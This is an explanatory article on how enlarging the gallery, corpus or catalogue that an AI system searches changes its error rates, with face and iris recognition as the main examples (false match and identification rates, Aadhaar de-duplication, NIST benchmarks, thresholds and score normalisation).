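# How enlarging the population an AI system searches or serves changes its errors

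## What a reference population is and how errors against it are counted

Many AI systems answer a query by comparing it with a stored population. A police face search compares a photograph with the faces in a database, a chatbot searches a company's documents before it replies, and an online shop's recommender uses the other items on sale and what other customers bought. A system's reference population is the set of people, documents, items or users that it compares a query with, or learns from, to decide what to return. That population usually changes after the system is tested. As it grows or its mix changes, the system can make more or fewer errors, different kinds of errors, or errors that affect different people, even if the model stays the same.

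Airport boarding is a simple case. On international flights out of the United States, a camera at the gate photographs each passenger, and software looks for that face among photos the government already holds. According to Defense Daily, a trade publication, the border agency keeps a separate set of photos for every outbound flight, so the software compares each traveller only with photos of people on that flight. In 2021 NIST, the US standards institute, which runs public tests of face recognition, simulated this with 567 sets of 420 people each. NIST reported that several algorithms could identify passengers from a single scan with an accuracy of 99.5% or better.

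Now suppose that an airport moves the same software, with the same settings, to the security checkpoint, where it has to compare each face with those of everyone flying that day, say 42,000 people. Each face now has a hundred times as many chances to resemble the wrong person, and the 99.5% figure comes from a test without those extra faces. Police searches have a similar gap between the number of images tested and the number searched, on a larger scale. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software behind the Police National Database on about 180,000 images (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025), while the database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

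### Verification, identification and the threshold

Face recognition does two jobs. In one-to-one verification, a person claims an identity, for instance by holding up a passport, and the software compares their live face with that one stored photo. In one-to-many identification, the software searches a collection for a face without a claimed identity. The image submitted for the search is called the probe, and the collection of enrolled people's images or templates is called the gallery. A watchlist is a small gallery of wanted people.

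In either job the software reduces each face to a list of numbers, its template, and computes a similarity score for two templates. Each vendor sets its own scale for that score. *Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides (Grother, 2026), gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent algorithm gave the pair a score of 6803.72 and another gave it 0.4118, and both scores meant a strong match. Such scores can be compared by their false match rate (FMR), the share of comparisons between two different people that score above a given level. The FMR was below one in two million for both scores. An algorithm from 2014 gave the same pair 2521, but 48% of comparisons between different people would have scored as high.

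The threshold is the score a candidate must reach for the system to report a match. The system's owner chooses it, and Grother treats it as a policy tool. Raising the threshold excludes more strangers but also rejects more true matches.

Identification also ranks the stored entries by their similarity to the probe. The top entry is called the rank-one candidate whether or not it is the right person, and there is one even when the person in the probe has no photo in the gallery. Which candidates are seen depends on how the owner uses the list. In one of Grother's examples, the top two candidates score 3.142 and 2.998. An investigator who reviews up to eight candidates, with no threshold, sees both of them and six more. An automatic system with a threshold of 3.0 reports only the first. If the second were the person sought, the investigator could still find them, but the automatic system would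 miss them.

The international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), separates mated searches, where the person in the probe is in the gallery, from non-mated searches, where the person is not, because the two go wrong in different ways. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of mated searches that return the right person, and the rate of missed matches is one minus the TPIR. A search can miss because the right entry scores below the threshold, or because the list has a fixed length and too many lookalikes rank above that entry. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of non-mated searches that return at least one candidate above the threshold. Without a threshold, every non-mated search returns only wrong candidates, so the FPIR is always 1 and is uninformative.

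The FPIR covers only non-mated searches, but a mated search can also put strangers on the list. If the right person is on the list too, whether above or below them, the search counts as a success and neither rate counts the strangers.

### Documents, items and users

A search engine or a chatbot can work in much the same way. A retrieval-augmented model is a language model that first retrieves passages from a corpus, or store of documents, and then uses them to answer. The user's question corresponds to the probe, and the corpus corresponds to the gallery. The retriever scores passages for similarity to the question and usually returns a fixed number of them, much like the investigator's list without a threshold. A question whose answer is nowhere in the corpus resembles a non-mated search, because the retriever still returns its best passages and the model has to detect that they do not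 contain the answer. A distractor, which is a stored entry that resembles the right answer but is wrong, corresponds to the lookalike.

The likeness has limits. A face search has one right answer, the person in the probe, even if the gallery holds several photos of them, so a new entry either shows that person or does not. A question may have many right answers, and the value of a new document differs from question to question. For example, an employee might ask a chatbot that answers from the company handbook how many days of leave new staff get. If the company adds a page of frequently asked questions that also gives the answer, the chatbot is more likely to find it. Adding the handbook of a foreign subsidiary with different leave rules adds a distractor. Last year's edition of the company's own handbook is also a distractor if the rule has changed since, but otherwise it is another source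 of the right answer.

A right answer is harder to define when the population is a catalogue of items. A film recommender takes a user's viewing history as its query and returns titles the user may like. Several hundred titles might suit the user, who will never see most of them, so nobody can list the suitable titles that the recommender missed. A larger catalogue contains more films that suit an unusual taste, but also more that look suitable and are not.

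A growing user base differs most from the face search. Many recommenders learn from other users, for example that people who watched certain films also watched another. The users are then both part of the reference population and the people the system serves. When a film service opens in a new country, the new users change the patterns behind everyone's recommendations and add queries of their own. Average quality can fall even if every earlier user gets the same recommendations as before, because the new users are harder to serve. It can also rise while some earlier users get worse recommendations. In a face search, a larger gallery alone cannot cause either effect, because the people in the gallery do not submit the probes.

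### What changes when a population grows

"The database has grown" usually describes three changes at once. All three happened in September 2026, when the Australian state of New South Wales opened its driver photos to the federal government's face matching (McConvey, 2026, *NSW opens driver photo database to Commonwealth face matching*).

Adding New South Wales drivers' photos to a face search increases the number of entries in the reference population. If the probe shows someone who does not drive in New South Wales, every added entry is a stranger who might look like them. The addition also changes the population's composition, meaning how it divides among groups such as sex, age, ethnicity, language or subject. A licensing authority's photos include hardly any children and a great many ordinary adults, while a police gallery may consist of people who have been arrested. Finally, there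 are more right answers to find. Before the change, a search for a New South Wales driver with no photo in any other searchable collection could only come back empty or return the wrong person, but now the population includes the right photo.

This last change also affects how errors are counted, because the same probe moves from the non-mated searches to the mated ones. It can no longer add to the FPIR, but it can now count as a hit or a miss. A larger gallery can therefore raise the share of non-mated searches that return a false positive while reducing the number of non-mated searches. Which effect is larger depends on whom the operators search for, not only on the size of the gallery.

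The airport case also changes size and composition together. NIST filled each simulated flight with people whose travel documents came from the same region of the world, such as East Asia or South America. A checkpoint gallery would hold a hundred times as many people and would also mix the regions. If error rates then differed from those at the gate, the whole difference could not be attributed to size. A tester would have to add strangers in the same proportions as before to isolate the effect of size, or swap some entries for others without changing the total to isolate the effect of composition, but few real databases change in either of these ways.

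### Three ways to count

False matches alone give very different figures depending on the denominator. The false match rate (FMR) measures them per comparison, and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) measures them per search, while an operator who has to deal with the consequences mostly cares about the total.

In the airport example, suppose that one comparison in a million between strangers produces a false match at the chosen threshold, and that the software compares the probe with each entry separately. These figures are invented but plausible. A non-mated search at the gate makes 420 comparisons, so about 0.04% of such searches return somebody (while the rates are small, the FPIR is roughly the FMR times the number of entries). At the checkpoint, each search makes 42,000 comparisons, so about 4% of non-mated searches return somebody. If 1,000 people a day who are not in the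 gallery walk past the checkpoint camera, there are about 41 false matches a day. The same 1,000 searches at the gates would produce one every two or three days. The FMR is one in a million in both places, so a vendor could truthfully advertise the same figure for both.

The total can also grow when the gallery does not. If twice as many such people walk past the checkpoint, the airport gets twice as many false matches, even if the FMR and FPIR stay the same. NIST's 2022 technical note *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* therefore treats the volume of searches as a separate factor. The expected number of false positives for a group is the number of searches for members of that group times the group's FPIR. The number of group members in the gallery affects the FPIR itself.

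Published error rates do not always make the divisor clear. London's Metropolitan Police compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and in 2024–25 its cameras raised 2,077 alerts, of which ten were false. POST gives the false positive rate as 0.0003%, which implies roughly three million scanned faces, so this is a rate per search. The rate per alert is about 0.5%, which is more useful to an officer deciding whether to stop someone. The rate per comparison of one face with one watchlist entry would be far below 0.0003%. All three rates would be correct, but none is enough to predict the errors from a watchlist ten times as long. ISO/IEC therefore require testers to state the number of entries, the length of the candidate list and the threshold along with any identification error rate.

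An error count also doesn't show whom the errors affect. In a live scan, an error affects the passer-by whom an officer stops. When police search a database for an unknown suspect, a false match affects someone in the database, whom the police may now take for the suspect. It does not directly affect the person in the probe, as NPL point out. Adding people to such a database therefore exposes them to errors that could not have affected them before. The term error profile covers how often a system errs, in which direction, and whom the errors affect.

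### Four views of growth

People who build, test and study these systems disagree about how growth changes their errors, and their views fall into four groups. The first is that every added entry is another chance of a false match, so a system that was safe with a small population becomes unsafe with a large one unless somebody adjusts it. Many engineers would answer that this describes a badly designed system, and that better algorithms and a well-chosen threshold can hold the errors steady as the population grows. Others think it matters who or what the new entries are rather than how many there are, because errors arise mainly among entries that resemble one another, and a small population of similar people can be worse than a large and varied one. The fourth view, which comes mostly from work on search engines and language models, is that growth mostly helps because a larger corpus is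 more likely to contain the answer. Someone could hold the first view for faces and the last for documents, but an operator whose database is about to double would act differently depending on which view they held.

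## The view that every added entry adds false matches

The case for this view starts from a short calculation. In a non-mated search of N entries, each comparison stays below the threshold with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, so that the result of one gives no information about the next, all N of them stay below with probability (1 − FMR)^N. Any other outcome is a false positive, and therefore

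FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

The formula goes back to John Daugman, the Cambridge computer scientist who developed the standard method of iris recognition. His report *Biometric decision landscapes* (2000) compares what an exhaustive search of a large database requires with what a check against one template requires. Later papers cite the report for the formula, including *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch, 2021).

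When N × FMR is well below 1, the formula gives almost exactly N × FMR, the shortcut used in the airport example. The table shows what happens beyond that range. Its last column gives the FMR an operator needs to keep the FPIR at 0.1%.

| Entries in the gallery | FPIR at an FMR of one in a million | FMR needed for an FPIR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 1 in 10 million |
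| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 in 1 billion |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 1 in 10 billion |

With a million entries, a search returns one false match on average, so the shortcut would give a 100% chance of at least one. The actual chance is 63%, because some searches return two or more false matches and 37% return none.

To keep the chance of a false match the same as the number of people searched (N) grows, the false match rate must fall in proportion. In *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*, Daugman warns buyers that a system that identifies people has to be roughly N times better than one that only verifies them. In Daugman's example, a verifier that wrongly accepts one stranger in a thousand would return a stranger 18% of the time when searching a database of 200 people, and 86% of the time with 2,000 people.

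Even with a better algorithm, every added entry adds false matches. An algorithm with a false match rate a thousand times lower can search a gallery a thousand times larger before it reaches the same false positive identification rate, but that rate keeps rising as the gallery grows further. The operator can also raise the threshold, and how many true matches are lost depends on how quickly high scores between strangers become rare. For irises they become rare very fast. According to the University of Cambridge's *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches*, tightening the threshold by one percentage point cuts false matches nearly tenfold, so a small adjustment makes up for a gallery about ten times larger. Other biometrics without the iris's random structure lack this property, according to the same page.

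### Why the best wrong score rises

A non-mated search, in which the person isn't in the gallery, produces N wrong scores, and the highest determines whether the search returns anyone. That score is likely to be higher when the gallery has more people, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest in a village. When the right person is in the gallery, their score depends only on the two images of them, so adding other people doesn't change it.

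If strangers' scores followed a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 scores would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the strangers' average, and the highest of a million about 4.9. A correct entry that scored 4 standard deviations above that average would rank first about 97% of the time in a gallery of 1,000 strangers, but in a gallery of a million, about 32 strangers would typically outrank it.

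Iris recognition shows the effect with only seven comparisons. People tilt their heads, so the software compares two irises at seven relative rotations and keeps the best fit. At a single rotation, two different eyes disagree on half of the bits on average. Keeping the best of the seven lowers the typical disagreement to around 45%, according to Daugman and Downing in *Searching for doppelgängers*, because the software has more chances to find a resemblance.

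The rising maximum also hurts searches that use no threshold, because a wrong person can outscore the right one. Friedman, Stern and colleagues (2022), in *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size*, measured how often the right person came first as the gallery grew. They began with synthetic people, each described by ten random features that changed slightly between two sessions. The right person came first in about 58% of searches with 1,000 people in the gallery, but in fewer than 15% with 64,000. The decline was linear in the logarithm of gallery size, so each doubling lowered the rate by roughly seven percentage points.

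They then repeated the test on police photographs of real people, with galleries of 1,000 to 9,000 and features from FaceNet, a face recognition network developed at Google. The line was again almost perfectly straight.

The performance levels in this study are a poor guide to current products, because Friedman and colleagues used only a handful of features so that they could observe a wide range of performance. The straight line also can't continue indefinitely, since the synthetic system's performance would reach zero somewhere below 300,000 entries. The number of real faces varied only ninefold, which is rather narrow for telling a straight line from a gentle curve. The better evidence for the general shape is an older US government test that the paper reproduces, in which the same pattern held as galleries grew to more than 600,000 index fingers.

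As the gallery grew in Friedman and colleagues' data, the rank-one rate fell, but the equal error rate, a common headline figure for verification, stayed level. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of strangers the system accepts equals the share of genuine pairs it rejects. The whole curve of false acceptances against false rejections, which they checked with up to 100,000 synthetic people, did not change either.

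The equal error rate pools individual comparisons. A larger gallery supplies more comparisons of the same kind, which makes the estimate more precise but does not systematically raise or lower it. The rank-one rate, however, depends on the single best score among all the strangers, which rises as the gallery grows. A vendor could therefore test a product on 1,000 people and again on 100,000 and correctly report the same equal error rate both times, even though the product was much worse at finding the right person in the larger gallery.

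The log-linear decline and the formula, in which a tenfold gallery produces about ten times as many false positives, both follow from the same rise in the best wrong score, though the decline may seem gentler. At a fixed threshold far out in the tail, a small rise in that score pushes many more searches past the threshold, while in a ranking it overtakes only the right entries that were already weak. Friedman and colleagues also found that extra features could restore the original 58%, and that each doubling of the gallery required about the same number of extra features. That modest requirement gives some support to the view that better algorithms can keep up.

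### Checking a whole population against itself

The number of false matches grows faster with population when an authority checks whether anybody has registered twice. It then has to compare everyone with everyone else, and N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. At a false match rate of one in a billion, checking a million people produces about 500 false matches, and checking ten million produces about 50,000, a hundred times as many.

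Daugman (2023), in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, compares this to the birthday problem, in which a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. In a biometric system with a given false match rate (FMR), a false match between some pair of people becomes more likely than not at about √(1.386/FMR) people. Daugman takes an FMR of one in a thousand as a good benchmark for faces, which gives just 38 people. This benchmark understates current face recognition, which can achieve an FMR of one in a million or better. But even one in a million gives only 1,177 people, and one in a billion gives 37,229. To compare 1.2 billion people with one another without a false match becoming likely, a system would need an FMR of about one in a billion billion.

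India has come closest to testing this. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) issues every resident a number, called Aadhaar, which gives access to subsidies and other services. Because people could gain by registering twice, UIDAI compares each applicant's ten fingerprints and two iris scans with those of everyone already enrolled. By early 2012 it was enrolling about a million people a day and checking each against a database of roughly 100 million, which amounts to the 100 trillion daily comparisons that UIDAI (2012) reported.

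In *Measurement of Very Large Scale Biometric Systems*, Nadhamuni, then UIDAI's head of technology, reported tests of the system when its database held 84 million people. Of four million test searches, 2,309 wrongly flagged someone as a duplicate, an FPIR of about 0.058%. In a separate test with 32,000 real duplicates, the system missed 11. According to the Deccan Herald's *Enrolment failure rate minimal*, that FPIR meant about 570 cases a day for manual review.

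Mathews (2016), in *Flaws in the UIDAI Process*, divided the FPIR from the same test by 84 million to get a false match rate of about seven in a trillion per pair, far lower than any figure in the table above. Mathews then applied the formula to 1.2 billion people and found that about 9.9 million of them, or one in 121, would match somebody else. At that size, a new applicant's chance of a false match would be about 0.8%. If a million people a day were still enrolling, reviewers would face more than 8,000 cases a day instead of 570.

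UIDAI rejected the projection in *Erring on Aadhaar* (2016), accusing Mathews of serious mathematical errors and of leaving out how the system operates in practice. Prakash (2016) replied that UIDAI had itself written in an earlier paper that the FPIR "grows linearly with the database size", and complained that UIDAI had published neither its own projection nor newer data.

Newer data appeared in the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India*. By March 2019, UIDAI had issued about 1.11 billion numbers after automated matching alone and another 8.9 million after manual de-duplication, which the auditor says it used where the automated systems had rejected an applicant's biometrics. Mathews's rate predicts about 4.3 million falsely flagged applicants for a database of that size, so the actual figure is about twice the prediction.

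This comparison is rough because the auditor does not break the 8.9 million down by cause, and some of them probably had nothing to do with chance resemblance. For example, Nadhamuni's slides mention enrolment operators who used their own biometrics to help residents. Still, millions of manual clearances are hard to reconcile with UIDAI's statement that the problem was "non-existent". They also show that an applicant could still get a number after a false match, as these 8.9 million did.

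The system also missed some duplicates, and UIDAI had cancelled about 475,000 of them by November 2019. Such missed matches do not multiply with the size of the database because, as WorldDAO's *Biometrics* explains, only a person's own earlier record can produce one. The document is a copy of the white paper of World (formerly Worldcoin), which scans people's irises to give each person a single digital identity.

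World's designers had to choose between two rules for rejecting applicants as already enrolled. If a match on either eye is enough, hardly anyone can enrol twice, but the designers calculated that the system would turn away too many newcomers after a few million users. If both eyes have to match, the system could serve billions. The designers' cautious early estimate for a single eye was an FMR of one in a million and a missed-match rate of 0.5%. If errors on the two eyes are independent, requiring both to match lowers the FMR to one in a trillion, but about 1% of people who try to enrol twice would succeed, compared with about one in 40,000 under the either-eye rule.

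Iris studies have tested the false match rates behind such plans at large scale. The usual method turns each iris into a code of 2,048 bits and declares a match when the share of bits that differ is below a chosen limit. Because neighbouring bits are related, comparing two different eyes is like tossing a fair coin about 245 times, and Daugman used that model to predict how often different eyes would match by chance. NIST later compared 315,000 iris images with 3.9 million from a population that lived and worked far from the first, making 1.2 trillion comparisons. At a limit of 33%, Daugman had predicted one false match in 3.1 million and NIST measured one in 3.4 million. At 28%, he had predicted one in 92 billion and NIST measured one in 40 billion, so the model was somewhat optimistic at that limit.

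*Empirical Assessment of End-to-End Iris Recognition System Capacity* (2023) reports that in the same NIST study, the FPIR for irises rose in proportion to the number of people enrolled. This is direct evidence for the N × FMR rule, at least when the limit is fixed.

An all-against-all check can also produce no false matches if the false match rate is low enough. The United Arab Emirates collected 632,500 iris codes at its borders, which form 200 billion pairs. *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* (2005) reported a false match rate below one in 200 billion at reasonable match thresholds. At a rate of one in a billion, the same comparisons would have produced about 200 false matches.

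### Where the formula's assumptions fail

The comparisons in a search are not independent, because they all involve the same probe. A blurred photograph or an ordinary-looking face may resemble hundreds of entries, while a distinctive face resembles none. The average number of false matches per search is still N × FMR, but they are concentrated in fewer searches than they would be if the comparisons were independent.

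Suppose a gallery has a million entries, the FMR is one in a million, and, as an extreme case, 1% of probes cause all the false matches. Each of those probes returns 100 strangers on average, and the other 99% return none. The FPIR is then at most 1%, instead of the 63% that the formula gives. Dependence of this kind makes the formula overestimate the share of searches that return a false match, though the total number of false matches is the same.

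Measurements on faces gave a similar result. Drozdowski and colleagues searched photographs of about 13,000 people with an open-source face recognition system and found that a version of the formula that treats women and men separately somewhat overestimated the false positive rate.

The amount of bunching depends on how unevenly resemblance is distributed among people. Biometric researchers call people who are unusually easy to impersonate lambs and those who are unusually good at impersonating others wolves. Daugman and Downing looked for both in the Emirates' data by calculating a false match rate for each of 250,000 eyes. They had to use a very loose limit because a stricter one would have produced too few false matches to count. About 12% of the eyes had more than twice the average rate, 0.57% had more than five times the average, and only about nine eyes had more than ten times. The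 assumption that everyone is equally likely to match a stranger is therefore close to true for irises.

The formula is less reliable for faces, because relatives tend to look alike. About 1% of people have an identical twin, and in NIST tests that Daugman cites, face recognition algorithms could not tell such twins apart. If both twins are in the population, a million people include about 5,000 pairs of identical twins, ten times the 500 false pairs that the formula predicts at an FMR of one in a billion. The formula therefore underestimates false matches, unless the test that produced the FMR included twins in their natural proportion. But the number of twin pairs grows in proportion to the population, while the number of chance resemblances grows with its square. At ten million people there are about 50,000 of each, and in larger populations chance resemblances outnumber twin pairs.

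Image quality can bias the estimate in either direction. If some probes are much worse than others, the false matches cluster in fewer searches and the formula overstates the FPIR. Friedman and colleagues describe an earlier theoretical model of the rank-one rate that assumed independent scores and fitted real results poorly until it accounted for image quality. But if the images in use are generally worse than those in the test, the FMR may be higher than the tester reported, so the formula would understate the errors.

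For irises, blur mainly causes missed matches, because it adds randomness to the code and random codes do not resemble one another. Daugman and Downing suspect that something the images share, such as the reflection of the same bright window, could produce false matches. *Uniqueness of Iris Pattern Based on AR Model* (2023) estimates a different maximum population for each set of iris images, depending on the quality of the images.

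Any error in the FMR carries over into the formula's result, and this can matter more than the lack of independence. The Centre for Internet & Society, the Indian research group where Mathews was a fellow, entered the specified error rate for UIDAI's system and got an FPIR of at most 0.0097% for 84 million people. UIDAI measured a rate about six times as high. An FMR can also be too high if the test data contain mistakes. When one person appears in the data under two names, the software correctly matches the two records, but the tester counts a false match. With 10,000 subjects, one such mistake means the measured FMR cannot fall below about one in 50 million, however strict the threshold is. NIST used two distant populations in its iris test to avoid this problem.

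The formula also assumes that a search consists of N separate comparisons, each with a score that does not depend on the rest of the gallery. NIST says that most face search algorithms work this way but a significant minority do not, and that for some of those the FPIR stays the same as the gallery grows.

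## The view that better algorithms can hold errors steady

Engineers have two ways to hold false matches steady as a gallery grows. The operator can raise the threshold each time, which Grother calls the typical remedy. With a good algorithm, this loses very few true matches because most of them score very high. Alternatively, the algorithm can judge the best score in a search against the other scores from that search, so that the operator can leave the threshold alone. According to NIST, the algorithms with a constant FPIR stabilise the few very high scores between different people that cause false matches.

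### What a higher threshold costs

The earlier bell-curve example, which measures scores in standard deviations above the strangers' average, can show why a better algorithm helps. Suppose an operator wants an FPIR of 1% at every gallery size and compares two imaginary algorithms. True matches score 6 on average with the weaker algorithm and 9 with the better one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases.

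| Entries in the gallery | Threshold needed | True matches missed, weaker algorithm | True matches missed, better algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.26 | 4% | 0.0001% |
| 100,000 | 5.20 | 21% | 0.007% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.61 | 35% | 0.035% |
| 10,000,000 | 6.00 | 50% | 0.13% |

A gallery ten thousand times larger needs a threshold less than two standard deviations higher. With the weaker algorithm, the operator loses half of the true matches by raising the threshold that much. The better algorithm also misses more people as the gallery grows, but it misses only about one in 750 with ten million entries.

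In real searches of 12 million mugshots, Grother finds some wrong matches with very high scores among the correct ones, and attributes them to mislabelled records, twins and siblings. Raising the threshold does little to remove them.

### Scoring a match against the rest of the gallery

An algorithm can correct for growth itself, because every search produces a fresh set of strangers' scores to compare with. Vendors generally keep their methods secret, so the following formula is only an illustration:

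adjusted score = best score − average of the next ten scores

Suppose the system reports a match when the adjusted score is above 2. In a non-mated search of 1,000 people, the best score is typically about 3.2 and the next ten average about 2.5, which gives an adjusted score of 0.7. With a million people, the figures are about 4.9 and 4.4, which gives 0.5. The best wrong score rises by 1.7, but the adjusted score changes by only 0.2 and stays well below the threshold. A threshold of 4.5 on the unadjusted score would produce an FPIR of about 0.3% in the small gallery and 97% in the large one.

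Normalisation can cause the system to miss a person who is enrolled. Suppose the right entry scores 6. In the small gallery the ten highest-scoring strangers average about 2.6, so the adjusted score is 3.4 and the system reports the match. In the large gallery they average about 4.5, so the adjusted score is 1.5 and the system misses the person, even though the two photographs are the same. The unadjusted threshold would have found the person both times. Normalisation therefore loses true matches much as a higher threshold does, but it does so automatically. A better algorithm that gave the right entry a 9 would still produce an adjusted score of 4.5 in the large gallery.

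This crude rule overcorrects, making false matches rarer in the large gallery than in the small one and needlessly losing some true matches. Dividing the result by the spread of the next ten scores would largely fix that. A more familiar normalisation, which subtracts the average of all the scores in the search and divides by their standard deviation, corrects for a probe that resembles everybody but not for a larger gallery. The scores of a million strangers have about the same average and spread as those of a thousand, so the highest wrong score would still rise.

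The next ten scores also have to belong to other people. If the small gallery held four more photographs of the right person, each scoring 6, the adjusted score would fall from 3.4 to 1.9 and the system would reject a correct match. An algorithm can avoid this by counting each person once, but only if someone has linked all of each person's records. When two agencies merge their databases, some of those links may be missing.

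More elaborate versions use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually high or low values, to model the highest scores and estimate the probability that the top one is a true match. But Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* that these methods still need a cut-off. The methods' statistical assumptions may also fail when conditions change.

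### Progress in NIST's tests

Algorithms have become much better at telling true matches from strangers. Machine Design's *Facial Recognition Software Improves* reports that the share of searches in NIST's tests that failed to return the matching face fell from 5% in 2010 and 4% in 2014 to 0.2% in 2018. The best results have since improved further on a gallery of 12 million people. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported a success rate of 99.88% for the French company Idemia in February 2023, or an error rate of 0.12%. By April 2025 the Japanese company NEC had reached 0.07%, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had taken first place on the 12-million gallery and had cut its errors in a separate test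 on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

These are the best of more than 300 algorithms. In *State of the Art in Biometrics*, Grother, Ngan and Watson tracked a single developer, the American company Rank One Computing, over a longer period, using a gallery of 1.6 million and holding the FPIR at 1%. Its algorithm missed 31% of enrolled people in 2018 and fewer than 0.3% in 2023. NEC's algorithm missed 0.15% at a stricter FPIR of 0.1%, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024).

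Rank One's 31% is far above the 0.2% reported for the same year, probably in part because of the threshold. In 2019 NIST found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a score too weak to distinguish a true match from a false one. With a strict threshold, such searches count as misses.

None of these results isolates the effect of a larger population on errors. NEC's error rate with 12 million people in 2025 was lower than Rank One's with 1.6 million in 2023, but the developers, years and test conditions differed. If an algorithm compares the probe with each entry separately, an FPIR of 1% allows one false match in 160 million comparisons when the gallery holds 1.6 million people, and one in 1.2 billion when it holds 12 million. To find out how many more true matches an algorithm misses under the stricter limit, a tester has to search for the same people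 with the same version of the algorithm in galleries of several sizes.

Grother's slides also describe a test in which Grother enrolled a 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with other photographs of the same face. Recent algorithms ranked the portrait first, with a high score, even when the search photograph was taken 17 years later or showed the head turned 90 degrees. They still failed on a few photographs, including one for which the portrait was not among the first 50 candidates.

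Grother says a leading algorithm will succeed every time if the person is enrolled, the stored photograph is not too old and the images are reasonably good. When those conditions fail, the miss rate can be far higher than the headline figures. A 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, an American face search company, searched a gallery of 1.6 million border photographs for people who had enrolled as young teenagers ten years earlier. It missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men.

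### When the images get worse

How well a threshold works also depends on the conditions in which it was chosen. Pangelinan and colleagues tested this with frontal, evenly lit police mugshots of 12,926 Black men. They built nine galleries from these photographs. Four held all the men, with one to four photographs of each, and the other five held 2,500 to 12,500 men, with two photographs of each.

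They then searched each gallery with the original probes, a blurred version, and versions reduced to 18×18 and 14×14 pixels. In the smallest version, the eyes are about five pixels apart. The nine galleries and four image qualities gave 36 combinations, and in each one the software had to determine whether the person was enrolled.

The researchers set the fixed threshold using original probes and two photographs of each man, at the point where the system was equally likely to reject an enrolled person and to accept someone who was not enrolled. For comparison, they also chose the ideal threshold for each of the 36 combinations, which no real operator could do because it requires knowing in advance who is enrolled. A third method ignored the scores and accepted a match only if ten separately trained matchers all ranked the same person first.

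The table gives results for 12,500 people. The first figure in each cell is the share of enrolled people whom the system accepted as enrolled, and the second is the share of non-mated searches that produced a false match.

| Probe | Fixed threshold | Ideal threshold | All ten matchers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8% / 0.2% | 99.8% / 0.2% | 100% / 6.1% |
| 18×18 pixels | 33.0% / 0.0% | 89.5% / 10.6% | 84.3% / 3.5% |
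| 14×14 pixels | 0.9% / 0.0% | 64.1% / 34.6% | 33.2% / 1.6% |

On the worst probes, the fixed threshold accepted between 0.6% and 1.7% of enrolled people, depending on the gallery. It produced almost no false matches, so an operator who monitored only those would have thought the system was working well. With the ideal threshold, the system found far more enrolled people, but about a third of searches for people who were not enrolled returned a false match. With images this poor, no threshold on these scores could have kept both errors low.

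In this experiment, image quality affected the ideal threshold much more than the gallery did. The ideal threshold lay between 0.455 and 0.519 in all nine galleries for the original photographs, and between 0.296 and 0.333 for the 14×14 versions. But the number of people varied only fivefold, so the results do not show that gallery size is unimportant. Pangelinan and colleagues make the same point, noting that NIST's largest gallery has about a thousand times as many people as theirs.

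An earlier experiment explains why the true matches disappeared. Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, blurred and shrank probes from the same mugshot collection, this time of men and women, and searched with three open-source matchers. Strangers' scores barely changed, but the right person's score fell, sometimes below a stranger's. One matcher ranked the wrong person first for more than 10% of the women when probes were 28×28 pixels, and for more than 1% with the heaviest blur, even though all the women were enrolled.

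Bhatta and colleagues call this a false positive identification rate (FPIR), but it covers only mated searches and uses no threshold, so it differs from the FPIR in the international standard. A system with a fixed threshold would probably have missed most of these women instead of returning a stranger, as happened in the later study.

Poor images can also raise the scores between different people. Grother shows a face of only 32×24 pixels that scored high against a different person, and reports that turning the head to the side increases both false matches and missed matches. Grother names low resolution and differences between demographic groups as the two technical causes of false positives in live identification. A fixed threshold can therefore produce false matches or missed matches, depending on the algorithm and on what is wrong with the image.

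Normalisation would help with only one of these failures. If a poor image raises the scores of strangers in general, the next ten scores rise too and the adjusted score stays low. But if the image lowers only the right person's score, as in the two mugshot studies, the adjusted score falls too and the system still misses the person. Checking the image before the search is more direct. Grother advises keeping abnormal images away from the network, and Bhatta and colleagues suggest measuring blur and resolution first, since both are easy to estimate.

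### Asking several matchers to agree

The rule that all ten matchers must agree uses no threshold. If the person is enrolled, every matcher should rank the right entry first. If the person is absent, each matcher returns the stranger it scores as most similar, and different matchers tend to return different strangers. With the original photographs, the ten matchers returned about four different people on average when the person was absent, and nearly always just one when the person was enrolled.

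The rule worked best on poor probes. When all ten matchers agreed on a candidate for an enrolled person, that candidate was correct at least 97% of the time, even with 14×14 pixels. At that quality, the top candidate was correct for only 66% to 84% of the enrolled people whom the ideal threshold accepted, depending on the gallery. On the original photographs, however, the rule was much worse than a threshold. With 12,500 people, its FPIR was 6.1%, about 30 times that of the fixed threshold.

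Using fewer matchers makes the rule more lenient. In the same gallery, two matchers agreed on a stranger in about 35% of non-mated searches with original photographs. But with the 14×14 probes, two matchers accepted 57% of enrolled people, compared with 33% for ten. An operator who stops using a threshold therefore still has to trade false matches against missed ones when choosing the number of matchers.

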